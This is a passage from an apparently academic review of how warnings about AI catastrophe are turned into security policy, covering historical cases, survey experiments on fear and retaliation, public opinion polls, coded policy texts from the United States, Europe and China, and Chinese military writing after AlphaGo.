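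The ozone treaty offers limited reassurance about AI. No country could threaten another by making more refrigerant, so fear of a rival gave governments little reason to refuse the treaty. Like the refrigerant industry, AI has relatively few leading developers, but governments expect military and economic power from it. A company that gave up its most capable AI system also could not simply sell a safer substitute, as refrigerant makers could. A ban on a few dangerous uses of AI would resemble the ozone treaty more closely than a ban on superintelligence would.

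### Comparing the four cases

Like the nuclear episodes, these four cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they cannot show how often alarm leads to war, regulation or neglect. Other warnings had much smaller effects. Around 2000 some scientists and writers feared that tiny self-replicating machines might consume the living world, but governments mostly treated nanotechnology as an industry with some health risks. In 1974 biologists warned about their own experiments with recombinant DNA and paused some of them. Two years later the United States issued safety guidelines.

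Memorable cases can mislead scholars. Those who start with Iraq tend to see exaggeration everywhere, while those who start with a surprise attack look for warnings that officials ignored. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tries to explain both exaggeration and neglect through interest groups. In this account, groups that profit from a fear keep promoting it after the danger has passed, but a new danger has no such group behind it, so the response is often slow. If so, people are more likely to ignore an early warning about a technology than to panic over it, at least until a government department or an industry finds the warning useful.

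The table compares what people said was in danger with what happened next. It also gives the strongest explanation, other than alarm, for the response.

| Case | Referent object | Named enemy | Response | Strongest alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1997–2001 | The American public | Terrorists and hostile states | Biodefence in the United States; a small al-Qaeda anthrax programme | Al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction, and Aum Shinrikyo had set an example |
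| Iraq, 2002–03 | The United States and its people | Saddam Hussein | Preventive war | Officials already wanted to remove Saddam, and 11 September made war easier to sell |
| Cyberattacks, 1991–2016 | American infrastructure and society | Spies, terrorists and various states in turn | Cyber Command, voluntary standards and failed legislation | Real intrusions prompted the military measures, and business lobbying limited regulation |
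| Ozone layer, 1974–87 | Humanity and other life on Earth | None | National bans and an international treaty | Cuts were cheap, producers were few and CFCs gave no country military power |

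## Survey experiments and opinion polls

Survey experiments randomly assign people to read different messages, so researchers can compare the messages' effects on a small scale. Historians cannot rerun the 1970s with calmer warnings about the ozone layer to see whether governments would still have banned CFCs.

How much this helps depends on the question asked. Someone who worries that AI could end humanity might want strict regulation, a faster American programme, an attack on a Chinese data centre or nothing at all, so a rise in worry is consistent with both the critics' argument and its opposite. Support for retaliation, meaning a strike on whoever carried out an attack, is closer to what the critics fear, because it means accepting that there is an enemy and that the government should use force. The main experiments on AI warnings measured worry and policy preferences, so the evidence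 on retaliation comes from studies of nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups.

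The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause one. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The June rise on a ten-point scale, 0.31 points, was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many would appear true by chance.

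Reading about AI catastrophe did not clearly reduce people's concern about present harms. The strongest evidence that it did came from the May experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger June experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The June participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, although they judged the two about equally serious if they happened. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

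That is good evidence about individuals, but institutions can be distracted in other ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A ministry whose ten AI specialists spend the year on extinction risk has nobody left to examine its welfare software, even if all ten care about both. So the complaint that safety organisations draw officials away from the ordinary failures of military AI could still be right.

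The experiments support only the first step in the critics' wider argument, that warnings raise the perceived stakes, and the effect is modest. Participants answered soon after reading, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasted. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and a petition for responsible development, but their article focuses on distraction and does not examine the later steps of the argument.

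Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Drawing on a test of messages with 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to press for AI governance, so they have a reason to find out which messages work but no obvious reason to prefer one. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to cause a public panic. Such warnings could still affect officials, who hear them in briefings and have the power to act.

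### The arms-race experiment of 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI race in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. They surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the results in 2019. Every participant read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars and that, according to leading analysts, an arms race was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article as well:

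- A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appeared in an article with the same warning, and spoke of using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two policies, each worded to include a drawback. One was for the United States to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The other was for it to work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

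Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed respondents' views. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but does not explain what the 27% is a percentage of. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both policies, and their ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.05). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off, because much of the public does not see one.

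The result somewhat supports the hypothesis that a warning about shared danger makes people less keen to race. But it is fragile, because the article quoting Hawking gave a similar warning and had no clear effect. The difference may come from Musk's reputation in 2018, small differences in wording, or luck. Musk has since founded an AI company and become much more partisan, so the same quotation might have quite a different effect now.

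Nationalist messages may still be harmful, even though the official's had little effect. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of hearing about a race for the first time. It also did not test a warning about AI itself. Musk and Hawking featured in articles about a war between countries, whereas the 2023 extinction statement did not mention any rivalry.

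### Fear of AI and support for military AI

More recent evidence seems at first to favour the critics. In January 2026 the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had predicted that people who saw AI as risky would be less supportive, but they found that each extra point of perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.10 points more support for military AI.

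This survey had no experimental treatment, so it cannot show that fear of AI causes support for military AI. The association is also small, since someone at the top of the risk scale would be only about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom if they were alike in everything else the researchers measured. Belief in AI's benefits had a much stronger association, at 0.45 points of support for each point on the benefits scale, and a general willingness to use military force was second at 0.17.

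Jungherr and his co-authors suggest that some respondents may reason as states do in a security dilemma. These respondents would see AI as dangerous but want their own army to have it because they expect other armies to have it. Two other findings fit this explanation poorly. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation supported military AI more, although people who feel safe have less need of it. Distrust of China also had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries.

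The researchers also suggest that people who consider AI important expect both great risks and great benefits from it. Some respondents may simply give high ratings to whatever they are asked about. The risk score averages four questions, on unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity, so a person who fears mainly for their job could score quite high. To find out whether warnings of extinction increase support for military AI, a researcher would have to show such a warning to half the respondents and then ask all of them about these six uses.

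In all nine countries, the fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six military uses of AI, although its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. People with a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that system, but they were no less supportive of military AI overall. If other surveys confirm this, campaigners could probably count on public support for limiting autonomous killing, but not for keeping AI out of the armed forces altogether.

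### When frightening messages lead to action

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, for more than sixty years, mostly in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what they recommended by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means that about 61% of the people who saw a frightening message would score above the average for those who did not, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

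The effects of fear appeals varied widely around the average. Fear appeals worked better when they described the harm as severe and the audience as personally at risk, and when the recommended action was needed only once, such as getting a vaccination. They also worked better with an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work. Messages without such a statement were less effective but did not generally backfire. Explicit mentions of death did not have the special effects that one prominent theory predicts.

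*Threatening communication*, a smaller analysis, included only the six experiments that varied the threat and the efficacy statement independently and then measured behaviour. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are not many, but they measured what people did, whereas many of the studies in the larger analysis relied on what people said they thought or intended.

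By these standards, the 2023 extinction statement was half a fear appeal, because it described an extremely severe harm but did not tell anyone what to do about it beyond making it a priority. Ordinary readers could do very little, but a defence minister could do a great deal. "Stay ahead of China" is a familiar kind of instruction, and a government can start following it alone, whereas an international pause needs the rival's consent. If officials respond to efficacy as patients and smokers do, frightened officials will favour whichever remedy looks achievable. This extrapolates a long way from health research, but it fits Paul Boyer's account of how the atomic scientists' campaign backfired.

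Tannenbaum and colleagues write that they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. They counted a message as backfiring if people moved away from what it recommended, so their analysis can't detect what critics of AI warnings worry about, which is that one speaker frightens people and another then persuades them to support a different remedy.

### Nuclear winter and support for a nuclear strike

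*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) came closer to the critics' question by testing whether learning about a danger to all of humanity changes how people want their government to treat an enemy. Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain on 25 January 2023, eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Half of each group first answered questions about nuclear winter and looked for a minute at two infographics about how many people could starve after a nuclear war. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia set off three nuclear weapons over Ukraine and killed at least 15,000 people, and rated five possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

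In the United States, 158 of the 750 people who had not seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike, compared with 131 of the 750 who had, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. In Britain the numbers were 157 and 135, a difference of 2.9 points. Ingram describes his results as statistically significant, but on these counts a standard test gives a probability of about one in 13 that chance alone would produce so large a gap in the United States, and about one in seven in Britain. Neither result meets the usual threshold of one in 20, although the two countries combined do, at about one in 40.

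Ingram emphasises a much larger fall, of about a third, among American Democrats and British Conservatives, whose parties were then in government. The number of American Democrats who supported a strike fell from 96 to 66, which is more than the whole decline in the country, so the number among all other Americans rose slightly, from 62 to 65. People may listen to such information more readily when their own side would have to make the decision. But researchers who compare enough subgroups usually find a striking result in one of them, and ScienceAlert notes that the report was not peer reviewed.

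With those reservations, the experiment is evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim. In the scenario, a named enemy had just used nuclear weapons, and information about a catastrophe for humanity made participants, if anything, a little less willing to strike back. The effect might have been larger if participants had not all been told already that the more forceful responses risked a wider nuclear war. Support also had little room to fall, since fewer than one in five people in either country supported a nuclear strike, while large majorities preferred sanctions.

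Fear of nuclear winter gives Americans a direct reason not to launch a nuclear attack, because the attack would help cause the winter. AI is different because bombing a rival's data centre would not by itself release a dangerous AI, and some people might see it as a way to prevent one. Whether a shared danger discourages people from using force probably depends on whether force would make that danger more likely.

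### Cyberattacks and anger

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) examined what makes people want to retaliate after a cyberattack. In October 2018, the researchers recruited 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Four groups watched realistic television news reports about railway terrorism, carrying a real local broadcaster's branding. In the reports, attackers either derailed a train, killing seven people, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards, either by hacking or by conventional means. A control group watched nothing. Everyone then rated their anger, their anxiety and their support for cyber or missile strikes on the attacker's military and civilian targets. The table gives the averages across the three countries, on scales from 1 to 6.

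| News report | Support for strikes | Anger | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly cyberattack | 3.26 | 2.21 | 3.29 |
| Cyberattack without deaths | 3.02 | 1.82 | 2.96 |
| Deadly conventional attack | 3.42 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
| Conventional attack without deaths | 3.23 | 2.17 | 3.11 |
| None | 3.33 | 1.36 | 2.35 |

Support for strikes was about 0.4 points lower after a cyberattack that only cost money than after a deadly conventional attack. When the cyberattack killed people, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People seem to judge an attack mainly by whether anybody dies. This may help explain why twenty-five years of talk about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" produced so little support for emergency measures, since Americans mostly lost money and data in the attacks they experienced.

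In the bottom row of the table, people who had watched no report supported strikes about as strongly as those who had just seen a deadly attack. Shandler and colleagues suspected that the control group, asked to imagine an attack, had imagined a very bad one, and a follow-up with 737 people supported this. The experiment thus shows that support depends on the kind of attack people have in mind, but not that watching the news made them more warlike. Polls about hypothetical AI attacks also need to be read with caution, because respondents will fill in the details themselves.

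The most important finding for AI is that cyberattacks made people angrier, and angrier people were more supportive of strikes. Anxiety did not explain support in the same way. This part of the evidence is weaker than an experiment usually provides, because the study could randomly assign the news report but not the anger. But it agrees with earlier work cited in the study, in which fear and anxiety increased support for precautions such as surveillance and lowered support for military action, while anger led people to want revenge.

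If the same is true of AI, a warning that nobody may be able to control the technology should mostly produce fear, because it gives people no one to blame. A warning that China is about to use AI to dominate the world does give them someone to blame. This research suggests that replacing the first kind of warning with the second would change what people feel as well as whom they blame. Fear without anger can still do harm, because some forms of surveillance are extraordinary measures.

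A real AI disaster could arouse anger even if nobody intended it. Shandler and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which uncertainty about who carried out a cyberattack sharply reduced support for retaliation. But they also describe research in which angry people wanted to punish groups that merely resembled the attacker. If it was unclear who caused an AI accident, a government that already had a rival in mind might find the public ready to blame that rival.

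### Polls and the wording of questions

In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". It was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too or not at all important to 22%. A politician could truthfully say either that more than three-quarters of Americans think leadership in AI is important or that fewer than half think it is very important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

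The question did not mention any trade-off. Gallup included one in a 2025 poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. In that poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% wanted faster development even with fewer rules. This is consistent with Pew's result, because many people want their country both to lead and to be careful, just as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents favoured both military investment and cooperation. But Gallup did not ask whether people would keep the rules if China then overtook the United States, which is the choice that advocates of racing say the country faces.

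Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while only 12% thought the United States was. A third were unsure. In 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked each person to rate just one of the two countries, 52% put China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46% said the same of America's. Americans may have lost confidence since then, or Pew's direct comparison may exaggerate a small difference. Either way, a candidate who campaigned on an AI gap, as Kennedy did on the missile gap, would find many voters who already believed in one.

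Answers about extinction depend even more on the wording. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The same month Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked how likely it was that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. People can reasonably be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. Campaigners who quote the first poll and sceptics who quote the second are therefore describing much the same public. The percentages have probably changed since 2023, but polls in any year are likely to find more people concerned about extinction than expecting it.

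Support for a pause varies too, though less. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of pausing some AI research, compared with 58% to 61% for several YouGov versions of the question, and thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, reported that 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. Respondents can easily agree to wait until AI is safe when the question leaves out who would decide that, how long it might take and what China would do in the meantime.

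None of these polls shows that the public has accepted extraordinary measures, because safety rules and the wish to lead the world in an industry are both part of ordinary politics. To measure securitisation, pollsters would have to ask whether people would accept secret programmes, emergency powers or strikes on a foreign laboratory, with separate questions for a danger to their own country and a danger to everyone.

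### Officials and the Chinese public

Ministers and generals don't necessarily react as the public does. They have advisers, classified information and an institution's interests to protect, and they hear the same warning many times from several sides, while a survey participant reads it once. For example, Ingram's participants became slightly less willing to strike after reading about nuclear winter, but officials drew conflicting lessons from the same science. According to NTI (2023), an American nuclear security organisation, some in the defence community feared that awareness of nuclear winter would make the threat of retaliation less credible. Others, like the Defense Department in its 1985 report, saw nuclear winter as a reason to strengthen deterrence.

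Public opinion can still limit what officials do or make their decisions easier to defend. Congress voted on the Iraq war in 2002, for example, a few weeks before the midterm elections. But a government that wants to build a secret AI programme may not need to persuade the public. It may need approval only from a committee of a dozen people, whose views opinion polls won't capture.

Most participants in these experiments also live in the United States or Britain, which is a serious gap because an arms race needs two sides. *Beyond Killer Robots* is an exception. It surveyed 1,000 people in China and found broadly similar attitudes there, including the association between seeing AI as risky and supporting its military use. Average support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries, but this comparison needs some caution because people in China may be more guarded about military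 questions than people elsewhere. In the related research on autonomous weapons, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have made the weapons look more acceptable than they would against another country's army.

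## What policy texts in the United States, Europe and China show

Pollsters rarely reach the officials who set AI policy, but these officials leave a written record in strategy papers and executive orders. Scholars of securitisation search these documents for patterns that a single reading would miss.

They often do this by coding. A researcher draws up a list of labels, or codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", attaches them to passages in each document, and counts how often each code occurs and how often two codes fall on the same passage. The writer is probably describing an enemy to beat if "threat" often appears with "adversary" and "militarisation", and more likely a hazard to manage if "risk" appears with "regulation" and "monitoring". Even a document that describes enemies throughout is only a securitising move, and its wording cannot show whether the audience accepted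 it.

### Threat and risk in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and the *New York Times*. They used 30 codes, taking some from securitisation theory and adding others after a first reading. The most common were security (1,367 uses), risk (1,135), control (659), militarisation (575) and regulation (457). Threat (383) and adversary (255) were less common. The table shows how often some of the codes appeared together in the same passage.

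| Code | With risk | With threat | With catastrophic | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarisation | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Relative to how often each code occurred, threat was more closely tied to security than risk was. About 23% of the threat code's uses coincided with the security code, compared with 13% of the risk code's. Security still appeared with risk more often overall, because the risk code was three times as common. Regulation was more closely tied to risk, coinciding with 6% of its uses and 2% of threat's.

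No passage in these texts received both the catastrophic and the militarisation codes, as the zero in the bottom row shows. This result matters most for the argument about AI warnings because critics expect officials to adopt the language of catastrophe and use it against a rival. Writers who mentioned catastrophe were usually discussing control or regulation. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because a writer can move from catastrophe to rivalry over many pages without putting the two in one passage. *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the 25 texts, does this. The "control" code is also ambiguous, since it could cover export controls as well as control over an AI system.

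Some of the government documents followed the logic of threats and others the logic of risks. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, risk accounted for 42% of the codes and regulation for 20%, while militarisation made up less than 2%. By contrast, militarisation accounted for 11% of the codes and regulation for 3% in the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in that report. Militarisation made up 44% of the codes in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

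Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think these differences come from each institution's structure and mandate. That is plausible but close to circular, because a commission on national security has to write about national security. A better test would compare what several agencies wrote about the same subject, or what one agency wrote before and after the warnings of 2023. They also considered whether the differences depended on who was president, since most of the threat language dated from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders, on the use of AI in federal agencies, was closer to the language of risk.

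The researchers found the 25 texts by searching government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Only two had no security framing at all, one of them a 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development. The sample therefore shows how officials write about AI when security is already the subject, but not how much of their writing about AI treats it as a security matter.

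A mildly worded policy can also rely on strong powers. Biden's order required companies to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models, a requirement that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to routine practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. But its legal basis, which the codes alone don't show, was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

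### Who speaks for humanity

The scientific and technical organisations mostly wrote about a danger to humanity. The clearest examples are the statements issued by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The scientists warned of catastrophic risks to everyone but asked for research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements as macrosecuritisation in the language of risk.

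The article puts the 2023 extinction statement on the threat side because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. Another coder could reasonably disagree, since the signatories asked for no extraordinary measures. Much of the evidence in such studies depends on these judgements, and the article reports no check on whether a second person would code the texts the same way.

Some influential texts from outside government, such as Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, put the nation first. Project 2025, a policy agenda from American conservative groups, called for an end to American help for the Chinese Communist Party's AI. Even press articles that rejected the idea of extinction tended to describe AI's lesser harms as risks to humanity.

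In this sample, scientists mostly worried about humanity and defence bodies worried about China. That division is compatible with the critics' argument but does not support it, because none of the texts shows an official redirecting the scientists' warning at a rival. The dates count against the argument, since the national security commission's report already treated AI as a contest with China in 2019, more than three years before the extinction statement.

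Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also doubt that national securitisation is always bad for other countries. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it would also keep those models from terrorists. A government that feared biological attack at home might require companies to limit what their systems can reveal about pathogens, which would make other countries safer too. They conclude that how the danger is framed and which measures are chosen matter more than whether the referent object is the nation or humanity. Nathan Sears, whose work they draw on, was more pessimistic. Other countries benefit in these examples because the government is worried about what the technology can do, and that benefit disappears once its main worry is falling behind a rival.

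### One word in three legal systems

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They used a program that moves a 15-word window through each text and records which terms appear in it together. It then calculates whether two terms appear together more often than chance would predict, given how common each one is. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

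Guo and Zhang build a network by linking terms that appear together more often than chance would predict. They measure a term's importance in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of other terms it links to directly. Eigenvector centrality also accounts for how well connected those terms are, so a term with a few links to well-connected terms can outrank one with many links to poorly connected ones. They treat degree centrality as a sign of what a government thinks the problem is, and eigenvector centrality as a sign of how it exercises power.

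| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.37) | Risk (0.39) | Safety or security (0.29) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.46) | Education (0.44) | Generated content (0.48) |
| Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

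They conclude from these results that the three governments mean different things by "safety". European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate before it goes on sale. American officials treat it as a system that has to work reliably in schools, workplaces and banks. Chinese officials treat it as a service whose output must not disturb social order. If so, diplomats could agree on a text about "AI safety" without agreeing on what to make safe. This might happen in the talks that Washington and Beijing were preparing in September 2026.

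The evidence that Americans think of safety as engineering is much weaker than it looks, because it seems to depend on one sentence. The window moves one word at a time, so a single mention of a term normally falls in 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, which implies that each occurs only once. Both are near the word "safety", probably in the same sentence. A term that occurs only once, near "safety", gets a high score because it never appears anywhere else. European officials used "robustness" near "safety" far more often, in 141 windows compared with 14 in the American texts.

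The European result rests on more data, since "safety" and "health" appear together in 715 text windows, although lawmakers repeated the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" throughout the EU's AI Act. In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the fusion of the two ideas that Guo and Zhang attribute to the Chinese state comes from the language.

They go further and argue that the differences make it impossible to align the three systems through technical adjustments alone. Experience in aviation suggests otherwise. American and European authorities work under different laws but accept many of each other's safety certificates, because they compared particular tests and parts without first agreeing on a definition of safety.

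Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitised AI and ask what happened afterwards, so their study does not test whether securitisation took place. They do find that none of the 20 terms most closely tied to "safety" in each set of texts is the name of a rival country. This offers only limited reassurance, because governments tend not to discuss their rivals in this kind of document. The AI Act, for example, does not cover military uses.

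Researchers at George Mason University compared the AI strategies of many countries and found groups with similar priorities, such as the members of the EU. China and the United States did not fit into any group, but both of their strategies were concerned mainly with global dominance, research and scientific expertise. The two governments therefore seem to have rather similar plans for leading in AI, although they regulate it quite differently.

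None of these comparisons shows what caused the wording. Biden's officials may have written about risk because of the extinction statement, because ChatGPT had just become popular, or because American agencies already wrote about technology that way. Guo and Zhang treat three years of documents as one set, so they cannot tell whether the language changed after a warning. They also acknowledge that officials may not do what the policy texts prescribe.

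### Von der Leyen and the claim of lock-in

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), a group with ties to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, claim that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions and "creating political lock-in effects", or commitments that governments can't easily reverse.

The first example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who quoted the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. Few leaders of her rank had repeated it so directly. She named no enemy and asked for no emergency powers. In the same speech, she praised the AI Act and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. She also offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers, so she was helping companies build more AI while warning about it. The Commission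 had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the warning cannot explain why Europe decided to regulate AI.

Their other examples are mixed:

- In 2024, Yoshua Bengio became chair of a group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The appointment gave one of the best-known people warning about AI real influence over the details of a rule book.
- The Center for AI Safety helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it, which is close to the opposite of lock-in.
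- Elon Musk, who has called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, became an ally of Donald Trump. An alliance between two men is not a policy, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office.
- The investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have close ties to Vice President JD Vance, which Bareis and his co-authors think helped to bring existential risk into the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen, however, wants AI to develop faster and has publicly ridiculed fears that it will kill everyone.

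These examples appear in the introduction to a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. Bareis and colleagues examine how the papers define AI, how they estimate probabilities and what they leave out, such as chips, energy and the power of large companies. Their criticism of the papers may well be right, but the review does not test whether the papers, or the warnings, changed any policy.

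The code of practice is the best evidence for their claim. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The finished code asks developers of the most powerful models to assess several serious risks, including loss of control. Companies and regulators will now organise work around that list, and removing an item would take effort. If the warnings helped put loss of control on the list, their lasting effect was published rules and paperwork. Bareis and his co-authors worry that such rules draw attention from present harms, but they do not show that the rules bring Europe closer to secrecy or an arms race.

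### How Chinese leaders and officers talk about AI

Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese views of AI comes from American analysts, so this discussion begins with Chinese texts and studies based directly on them. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He attributes the success of this language partly to old anxieties about China's technological weakness and partly to the Communist Party's concern for its own survival.

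This differs from the process that the Copenhagen School described. An elected leader uses alarm to obtain permission for extraordinary measures, which China's leaders rarely need. They do need officials and companies across a very large country to put money and effort into the same project. They can use a warning to coordinate that work without seeking emergency powers, because the government already has them.

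In a later book, Zeng argued that economic aims drive Chinese AI policy more than security does. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, read policy documents and news reports alongside fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, and found that the state's language of development had converged with that of international capital. A coder looking for threats could find them in the same documents but could easily overstate their importance, since many of the readers were local officials hoping to attract investment.

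The national framing also came well before the warnings of 2023. According to China Brief (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. It was one of the first times China's top leaders explicitly treated AI as a source of national power.

#### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

The best evidence of what changes Chinese behaviour comes from the military's reaction to AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Within weeks, Chinese military scholars had held a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure the reaction. He used synthetic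 control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases that the event did not affect. He found that AlphaGo caused a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on AI.

Xiao also looked at the military researchers' writing and concluded that they "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities" (quoted in Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). They saw a British laboratory's success at Go as a sign of American power.

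Unlike the text comparisons, Xiao's study was designed to estimate an effect, but it measures articles rather than weapons or budgets. After the Chinese government published a national AI plan in July 2017, officers had career reasons to write about AI whatever they thought of the AlphaGo match. The plan may itself have been partly a response to AlphaGo, which would make the effects of the match and the plan hard to separate.

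The cause was also a demonstration of ability, not a warning of catastrophe. This weakens the case for blaming warnings, since a rival may respond to what a system does even if nobody calls it dangerous. A warning could still do harm by advertising a capability, as the warnings about anthrax may have done. An officer who regards an AI company as an arm of the American state may conclude from its warnings only that its next system will be extremely powerful. Xiao's evidence does not show whether any officer has reacted this way.

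ChatGPT had a similar effect on civilian policy. Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that its success made Chinese leaders worry about falling behind the United States and about a chatbot spreading ideas hostile to the party. They responded with rules for generative AI to protect domestic stability. The two worries conflict, because strict rules slow down the companies that are supposed to catch up. The regulator's draft of April 2023 was severe, and the version it issued that July was noticeably looser.

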